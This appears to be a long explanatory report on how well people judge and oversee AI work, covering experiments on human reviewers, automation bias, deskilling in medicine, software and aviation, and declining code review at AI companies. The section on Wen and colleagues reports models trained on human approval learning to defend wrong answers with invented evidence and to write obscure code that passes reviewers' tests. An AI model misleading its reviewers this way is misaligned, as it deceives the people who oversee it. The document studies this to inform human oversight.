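However, a company may have protections that a benchmark leaves out, such as security scanners, programmers who review the code, and a release to a few customers first. Benchmarks also don't measure how much harm a fault would do. The function that lets Ben cancel Ana's booking could ruin the business if it ran on a public booking site, but it would be a minor nuisance in a tool that three colleagues use to reserve a meeting room.

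## Experiments on how well people judge AI work

Anyone who reads the booking site's cancellation function ought to notice that it never uses the customer's name. To test whether people do notice such faults, researchers give them AI work already known to be right or wrong. They count how often people accept wrong work and how often they reject right work. Both numbers matter, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault but also reject all the correct work.

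A reviewer might approve the faulty function because three minutes was too short to read it properly. An experimenter could test this by giving similar judges the same work with different time limits. The reviewer might instead lack expertise, since someone who has never heard of a race condition won't find one even in three hours. The experimenter could test this by comparing novices with experts on the same work, with the same time limit. Finally, training may have rewarded the AI for winning approval, which can make its mistakes harder to see. The experimenter could test this by keeping the judges and the time limit the same and comparing a model's work before and after that training.

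### Judging answers against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran a before-and-after experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. The models were small even for 2024.

In the reading task, 35 freelancers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests of their own. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

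Wen and colleagues used substitutes for human approval during training because asking people to rate every answer would have been too expensive. For the reading task, they trained one scoring model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on the preferences of users who compare chatbots online. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because their human judges also relied mostly on a few simple tests.

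| Task and training signal | Judgments that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the share of their answers that judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

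The judges tried just as hard after the models were trained, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer than before on the programs. But the models had become better at defending wrong answers, with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their programs had also become harder to read. In one case, the untrained model put its mistake in a separate function, where judges could easily find it. The trained model wrote hard-to-follow nested loops that passed every test the judges thought of. Its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

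When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead of for winning people's approval, its mistakes misled people far less often. This supports their view that rewarding approval had made the mistakes more misleading.

The experiment didn't vary time or expertise, so it can't show how much more of either would have helped. Time was short, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Small groups of readers with no time limit had supplied the benchmark's correct answers, so people could do the task, at least when no model was arguing for the wrong answer.

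Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since disputed how the models came to be misleading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report what they call major bugs in the code. In the reading task, the scoring model never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding plausible. The model in training usually saw a passage cut so short that it didn't contain the answer. Under those conditions, a model can learn to argue convincingly but can hardly learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one of the three setups, they found no evidence for the original claim.

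The critics do not dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Their criticisms concern the training, not how the judges marked the answers. The experiment is therefore still good evidence that hurried judges accept more wrong answers when the arguments are more convincing, but weak evidence that ordinary training makes models argue this way.

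### Newer models, students and experts

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 use more capable systems, and people still accept many wrong answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on the assistant.

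When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant with the perfect record 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the perfect assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. Participants trusted the assistant from the beginning and stopped only when they saw evidence of mistakes, rather than starting out wary and slowly coming to trust a good one.

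The participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When the researchers first tried out the questions, each with two possible answers, students got 47% right, about the same as guessing. The results therefore apply mostly to people who ask AI for help with things they don't understand, and they show how much those people depend on finding out what was true. With slow faults, like the one that fills the booking site's disk, people find out too late.

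Students did no better with work in a subject they were studying. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged answers from GPT, Claude and Gemini models to questions about digital circuits. On the seven questions where no model matched the official solution, 68% of the students' judgments marked a wrong answer as correct. Asking students which model was right may have encouraged them to pick one. The researchers think the students judged the answers by how plausible the explanations sounded. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small group of evaluators similarly took dense text with many references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

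Experts find more errors, though they also miss many. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in its output and asked experts to check it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. They caught more of the errors where the AI had wrongly reported something (51%) than where it had missed something (40%).

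The experts also didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI's output contained a planted error and 17% when the output was correct. An organisation that counted only revised ratings would conclude that these experts could hardly tell good output from bad, although their stated doubts show that they often could.

When faults are rare, most of the objections raised by reviewers with these detection rates would be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 pieces of work were faulty, the reviewers would catch 22, miss 28, and wrongly flag 95 sound ones. Their colleagues might well stop listening to them, because more than four in five of their objections would be mistaken.

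### Automation bias, and laws that rely on human oversight

Psychologists studied how pilots and other operators use automated aids long before chatbots existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed these studies and described two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias. Omission errors happen when people miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, such as when a reviewer doesn't look for a permission check in the cancellation function because a security scanner passed the function. Commission errors happen when people follow wrong advice from the aid despite contradictory information.

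Both experts and novices made these mistakes, whether alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented them. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of this to attention. People watch an automated system less closely when they have other tasks to do, and simple practice doesn't fix this. So experts who are told to be careful may still miss faults when they are busy. But the review covers aids that are older and simpler than today's AI systems, and kinds of training that haven't been studied might work.

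Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that people who decide together with an AI system also often do worse than the better of the two would alone. People who could reliably tell when the AI was right would do at least as well as the better of the two, because they could follow it in those cases and trust themselves in the rest. Margondai and colleagues warn that the largest analysis of such experiments mostly covers simple systems that predate the leading language models, and that the results vary greatly.

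Many governments nevertheless rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't do the checking the policies expect of them. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem legitimate, so governments can use them without fixing the underlying problems.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has since made a similar point. It warns that human oversight can create unfounded expectations among both the organisations that use automated decisions and the people affected by them (EDPS, 2025).

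Green's second criticism can be right even if human checking is useful, and experts who catch 44% of errors are well worth having. But if a law requires a person to approve each decision and sets no requirement for how many errors that person finds, a reviewer who catches none satisfies it as well as one who catches 44%.

### Professionals working on their own projects

Professionals should be better judges of AI work than the people in most experiments. A freelancer in an experiment may have three minutes and a small bonus as an incentive. A programmer responsible for a live system knows the code, can spend a day on a difficult change, can send it back and ask for something simpler, and has to repair it if it fails.

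Other differences make errors harder to catch at work than in an experiment. Paid judges know that some of the answers are wrong and have nothing else to do. In the *EduPanel* experiment, about a quarter of the ratings involved a planted error, so raters had reason to stay alert. A programmer might review forty changes in a row without finding a serious fault, with a deadline approaching and messages coming in. Short experiments can show that a cause such as missing feedback affects people's judgment, but the error rates they measure could be higher or lower than those of a given company's reviewers.

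These experiments also seldom cover open-ended professional work, where the only ground truth may be the opinions of other experts. In OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, experienced professionals compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which. Margondai and colleagues note that these professionals agreed only to a limited extent.

METR's 2025 trial came closer to normal working conditions, though it tested how well people judge speed, not quality. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

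These people were doing their own work and had good reason to care how long it took, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. They couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI. Their mistake doesn't show that they also misjudged whether the code was correct, which they could test.

A follow-up that METR began in August 2025 suggests that AI no longer slows such developers down. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers were an estimated 18% faster (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include no effect.

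METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred others. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

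The follow-up therefore changes the estimate of how AI affects speed, but it doesn't show that developers have become good at judging that effect. METR still warns that developers' own reports can be quite unreliable. Some evidence suggests that their predictions are better than chance. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

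### What Claude users do with the answers

Records of everyday use avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they rarely include correct answers to check the AI's work against. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, analyzed 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026. When Anthropic announced the findings in August, it wrote that even people who direct Claude's work vary in how much they understand of what it produces. The study classified what users did with Claude's answers, but it didn't test users' understanding or check whether the answers were right.

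In conversations with a task whose stakes Claude could rate, 56% involved consequential or high-stakes work, such as contracts and financial decisions. Users mostly reworked the output. They mainly used it unchanged in 21% of conversations about the most trivial tasks, and this share fell to 13% for the most serious.

At the highest stakes, however, users adapted and criticised the output less than they did one level below. Adapting fell from 60% of conversations to 52%, while asking for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues describe this shift in their results as users scrutinising the output before relying on it, but warn in their conclusion that it might weaken human oversight where it matters most. Either could be true, because a person who asks Claude to explain a contract clause may be testing the answer or looking for a reason to accept it.

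The labels are also uncertain because Claude assigned them and nobody read the conversations it labeled. The researchers had refined each question on ten public conversations until Claude's labels matched their own, up from 56% agreement at the start. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question requires a judgment about every conversation, Claude will make one even when it has little evidence.

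Polished output may discourage checking. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, a study of Claude conversations, found that users were less likely to check facts or question the reasoning when Claude produced something like a small app or a document. The Decoder reports declines of 3.7 and 3.1 percentage points, respectively. These declines are small, and users may have tested the app after the conversation ended.

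People probably do much of their checking outside the conversation with the AI. When Anthropic asked experienced Claude users how they check its work, they most often said they compare it with other sources, such as documents, tests, other people or another AI. They said the biggest obstacle was a lack of expertise in the subject, not a lack of time. If they are right, access to an expert would help them more than extra time with an answer. But these are self-reports, mostly from daily users, and no experiment has yet confirmed them by varying time and expertise separately.

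## Studies of whether relying on AI weakens the people who check it

If experienced users are right that they mostly lack expertise, it matters whether relying on AI leaves people with less of it. Engineers worried about this long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person watched it. Designers automate what they know how to and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over in an emergency. The operator therefore gets little practice but needs more skill than usual when something goes wrong.

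Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. Watching the computer didn't build the skills that running the plant did. Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Some managers made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. At one plant, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was there to stop them.

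Suppose a programmer reviewing the booking site's code misses the race condition in the cancellation function. They may have lost the skill of finding such faults through lack of practice, or never learned it because they started work after AI took over the coding. Or they may have the skill but not have looked for a race condition. A refresher course could restore a lost skill, but it would do little for a skilled reviewer who isn't paying attention.

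### Doctors who work without AI on some days

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the system was on some days and off others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

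Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI on, the rate was 25.3%, higher than on the later days without AI but lower than before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse.

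But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when they search for polyps, so they couldn't rule out that doctors found fewer adenomas because they were hurrying rather than because they had lost skill.

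The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't recorded.

Other details make skill loss less certain. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Most of the fall in the detection rate came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average even when skill doesn't change, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the centres that started highest.

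In a letter about the study by Budzyń and colleagues, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who use AI may search each image less closely and spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They see no harm in this if hospitals make sure doctors can still manage without AI. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than give a definitive answer.

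A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
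|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly from the first period to the last. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors ranges from a fall (to about 23%) to a rise (to about 31%), so the trial could have missed a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had gained about 17 months of experience by the last period, which may have hidden a loss.

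Their study measured performance after the doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may be temporary. Temporary harm would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a Japanese hospital that used AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. This study was also observational, and three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

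### Developers who learn with AI

Researchers can test more directly whether AI stops people from learning a skill in the first place, because they can randomly assign who uses AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

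The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI code most needs. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they solved these errors themselves.

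The scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| Use of the AI assistant | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
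| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Half of these developers scored about as well as people without AI, or better. The lowest scores came from those who left the checking to the assistant. But the groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The experiment shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that asking for explanations would protect everyone.

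The experiment lasted about an hour, and the developers didn't need Trio for their jobs. Someone who had to maintain the code for years might make more effort to understand it. But Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which need less human involvement than a chat assistant.

People can also do worse without AI for reasons that have little to do with skill. In a reading experiment with 168 participants, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) compared people who had just lost access to an AI assistant with people who had never had one. On the last three problems, which everyone did unaided, those who had lost the assistant solved 76%, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more problems. They are unlikely to have lost reading skill during the experiment, so the result probably reflects less effort. The Polish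 doctors might likewise have searched less carefully on days when the AI was off.

### Airline pilots

Pilots have relied on automation for decades. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varied the level of automation, and introduced faults. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. How well they did the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. In an interview with Inside Science, Casner compared hand-eye skills to riding a bike and said that cognitive skills require a person to stop and think.

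This pattern is worrying for people who check AI work, since reviewing code or a contract is almost entirely thinking. But Casner and colleagues didn't follow the pilots over time, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Attention also played a part. Cockpit designers had hoped automation would give pilots more time to plan ahead, but the Flight Safety Foundation reports that pilots' minds sometimes wandered in the same simulator sessions when little was happening.

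Some pilots who seem to have lost a skill may never have had it. According to NASA slides, airlines train pilots for abnormal events using a single example of each. A pilot may learn to handle that example without learning to recognise the same problem in another form.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Gan and Gan report that the pilots' recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or the time since flight school. This suggests that even manual skills need some upkeep, but the finding is a correlation, and pilots who get more practice may differ in other ways.

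### Practice as a job requirement

Bainbridge's proposed remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them simulator practice if that was impossible. Some regulators already require something similar. Gan and Gan set out the current US rules:

- **Airline pilots** must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.
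- **Nuclear reactor operators** must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to keep their active status. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary.

The pilots' rule guarantees practice at landing, but not at diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. The reactor rules are closer to what people who check AI work would need, because they cover abnormal events and require a test. Encouraging practice without measuring it may achieve little. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, a government inspector found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often they did.

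People can practice outside routine work. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A software company could give its reviewers old faulty changes to diagnose without AI, instead of having them write everything by hand. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about, so training has to teach general strategies as well as responses to known problems. Operators of the most reliable automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to step in. But in Gan and Gan's model, a company has the least incentive to pay for training on these systems.

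Not every tool that takes over mental work makes people worse at it. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. But a student with a calculator still has to work out which calculation to do, whereas an AI system can produce the whole solution. Margondai and colleagues treat it as an open question whether this difference matters.

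### What would show that less practice causes worse checking

None of these studies tested whether people who practise less become worse at checking work done by AI. To find out, a company could randomly assign 60 reviewers to two groups for a year. One group would spend a day a week writing and reviewing code without AI, while the other would have AI for all its work, with the same workload. Every few months, both groups would look for known faults in the same code without AI.

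The experiment would have to be fairly large. If reviewers normally find 44% of the faults, as the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos did, each group would need about 1,050 attempts to find a fault, or 35 from each of 30 reviewers, to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 38%. In practice it would need more, because results from the same person tend to be similar.

The researchers would also need to separate skill from attention. In some tests, they could tell reviewers that the code contained a serious fault and pay them for finding it. If the gap between the groups disappeared, the reviewers without regular practice had probably not been looking hard enough. If it remained, the researchers could give those reviewers practice and see how long they took to catch up. They could also include new recruits and test them at the start to see whether AI had kept them from learning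 skills that older colleagues already had.

Getting people to work without AI might be the hardest part of these studies. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second pilot, about 25% still did so after explicit warnings. The researchers eventually switched to a platform that let them record participants' screens.

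## Records of code review in working software teams

Most software teams keep a permanent record of who reviewed each code change, what they wrote about it and who approved it. Researchers can use these records to see how working programmers check code without recording anyone's screen.

A programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the team's shared code. A colleague reads the changed lines, comments on some of them, and approves the change or asks for corrections. After approval, somebody merges the change, which makes it part of the product. If the booking site's cancellation function had gone through this process, a reviewer might have asked why the code never uses `user`.

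### What review does besides finding bugs

That question could fix the fault and also teach the author that every request needs a permission check. The reviewer would then know how refunds work if one went wrong a year later.

In 2013, researchers at Microsoft asked developers why they reviewed code, and the most common answer was to find defects. But *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) reports that only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects. In the rest, people taught each other, shared context, suggested better approaches and kept up the team's habits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that the reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the code change.

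Teams got much of this shared understanding by accident. Osmani (2026) says in *Agentic Code Review* that junior programmers used to write code more slowly than their senior colleagues could read it, so reviewers kept up even though nobody had planned for this. AI agents now write code far faster than anyone can read it.

### Open-source AI projects, 2024 to 2026

Bodkin and colleagues measured how review changed in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

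A change counted as AI-assisted if an AI tool had left a trace on it, such as a "Generated with Claude Code" note, an AI agent's account as the author, or a name that a tool assigns automatically. In the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of changes had such a trace. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no trace and some projects erase traces when they merge changes. The changes with no detected AI include an unknown amount of AI-written code.

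The study followed 337 people who contributed regularly in every period. The median amount of code they submitted rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. The median rose by 202% among those with detected AI use and by 132% among the others.

The table compares early 2024 with June 2026. The last column covers accounts that merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, and the other columns exclude these accounts. The last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

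| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected | June 2026, high-volume accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 78% | 79% | 71% | 20% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 | 732 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

For changes with no detected AI, the review rate stayed at about 80%. Comments per line fell by more than half, mostly because the average reviewed change grew by 65%. The number of comments per reviewed change also fell, by about a quarter. AI-assisted changes got as many comments each as the others but were longer.

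People reviewed about half of the changes from high-volume accounts in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026. These accounts' share of merged changes also grew from about 5% to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts by volume alone and make no claim about how much of the code AI wrote.

If we count every kind of account, the share of merged changes that no other person reviewed rose from about 24% to 32%, but the rise comes from projects that joined the sample later or were less active. In the 332 projects active in every period, the share was 24% in early 2024 and 22% in June 2026, though comments per line fell by about as much there as elsewhere.

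Bodkin and colleagues warn that the number of review comments, whether falling or steady, doesn't prove how well people understand the code. A reviewer might discuss a change in a meeting, or have less to say because an AI reviewer has already caught the obvious mistakes. The study also leaves out the summaries that reviewers write at the end, and it counts automatically generated files as code. The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes. Because review records can't settle what people understand, Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors ask developers to explain their work.

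### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025), which builds coding agents, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They mostly delegated tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", because only someone with experience would see what was wrong with it.

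Some of the employees surveyed worried that relying on Claude would cause them to lose the skills they need to supervise it, which Anthropic calls the paradox of supervision. Many also took questions to Claude that they would once have asked a colleague. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

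Ten months later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a poll of 130 research staff that March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks even that was somewhat high. The quantity still matters for reviewers, because somebody has to read each line, check it in some other way or accept it on trust, whether or not it is useful.

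Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they merge, though a person still has to approve them.

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made a type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The drop is strong evidence that the fixes worked, but weaker evidence that none of them broke something else. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the fixes the engineer read.

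Another employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps by which companies adopt AI and placed Anthropic on the third. According to Bodkin and colleagues, people at that step manage an automated process and intervene only in exceptional cases.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. People were still steering them, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that people who don't understand the code can still intervene when a result fails.

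OpenAI's researchers also ask each other for help less often. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments. OpenAI presents this as agents removing a bottleneck, which is probably true, but researchers may also learn less about one another's work.

Some OpenAI staff say they have mostly stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam, who has worked there for almost five years, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research done by models. He adds, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy produced. In roon's view, people were still reading the code one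 or one and a half model generations earlier.

These are two people's impressions, one of them from a warning about the dangers of AI. They are consistent with the growth in volume but don't show how much code the average researcher reads. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company's published figures measure whether staff understand the code.

### The dispute over reading code

Programmers disagree about whether this is a problem. In September 2026, Thorsten Ball, who builds coding agents, published a list of predictions that began with "code review will die." Osmani agrees that people will stop reading most code line by line, although two years earlier he had advised programmers to review every line that AI wrote. He still thinks every change needs some kind of review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it. He thinks how soon a team can stop reading code depends on how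 hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Osmani also helps build a coding tool, and says he isn't neutral.

In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) goes further and makes it a rule never to read the code. For a service that reports live football scores, he would write down what users need: the scores match the games, replies arrive within 200 milliseconds, and no passwords leak into the logs. AI agents write the code and the tests, and different models review the work. Martin then tries the product as a user would.

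He doesn't claim that this is safe. He says that if everything passes, he knows of nothing to fix, though there may still be faults. He accepts some extra faults in return for speed, and expects AI to repair them quickly. He also concedes that review was how people learned the code and found out what their colleagues were building, and that teams will now need another way to do both.

Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues that people can't hand their understanding over to AI, and that nobody can really own software without understanding it. He makes exceptions for prototypes, personal software, and cyberattacks, in which the attacker directs the risk at other people.

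The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Osmani also says that a solo developer with no users can rely heavily on automated tests, and that code needs more careful review if a failure would have serious consequences, it will last for years, or many people have to understand it. They disagree mainly about live products that other people depend on.

Detailed requirements can replace some code reading. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that work with coding agents needs to be specified in enough detail that people can check whether the result is correct. But, as with tests, somebody has to think of each requirement, including that Ben can't cancel Ana's booking. Martin may think to ask about leaked passwords because he reviewed code by hand for years. It is less clear how someone who has never read much code would learn to write such requirements.

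Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, software professionals had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

This suggests that people don't need a programming background to get working code. But Anthropic counts a success as verified when there is evidence such as passing tests, saved code or a user who confirms that it worked. It can't see what happened to the code later, so a session that produced the faulty cancellation function could still count as a verified success.

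### Defects and incidents after teams adopt AI

If reading less code does harm, teams that use more AI might be expected to have more failures. Figures from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, suggest that they do. Osmani reports the results, published in March 2026 and based on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high AI use:

- the number of incidents per pull request rose by 243%, to about 3.4 times its earlier level
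- the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%
- the median duration of a review rose by 442%
- merges without any review rose by 31%.

Osmani concludes that reviewers couldn't keep up, so code began to merge unread without anyone deciding that it should. This is plausible, but unreviewed changes can't explain most of the rise in incidents. If their share of all changes rose by 31%, from 10% to 13.1%, and every incident came from an unreviewed change, incidents per change would still rise by only 31%, unless those changes had also become riskier.

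Most of the increase must therefore have another cause. The code may have got worse, or reviewers may have approved more changes without reading them carefully. The longer reviews don't show which, because a review can take longer when the reviewer is more careful or when the change sits in a queue. Teams that adopted AI heavily may also have changed in other ways, such as taking on more ambitious projects.

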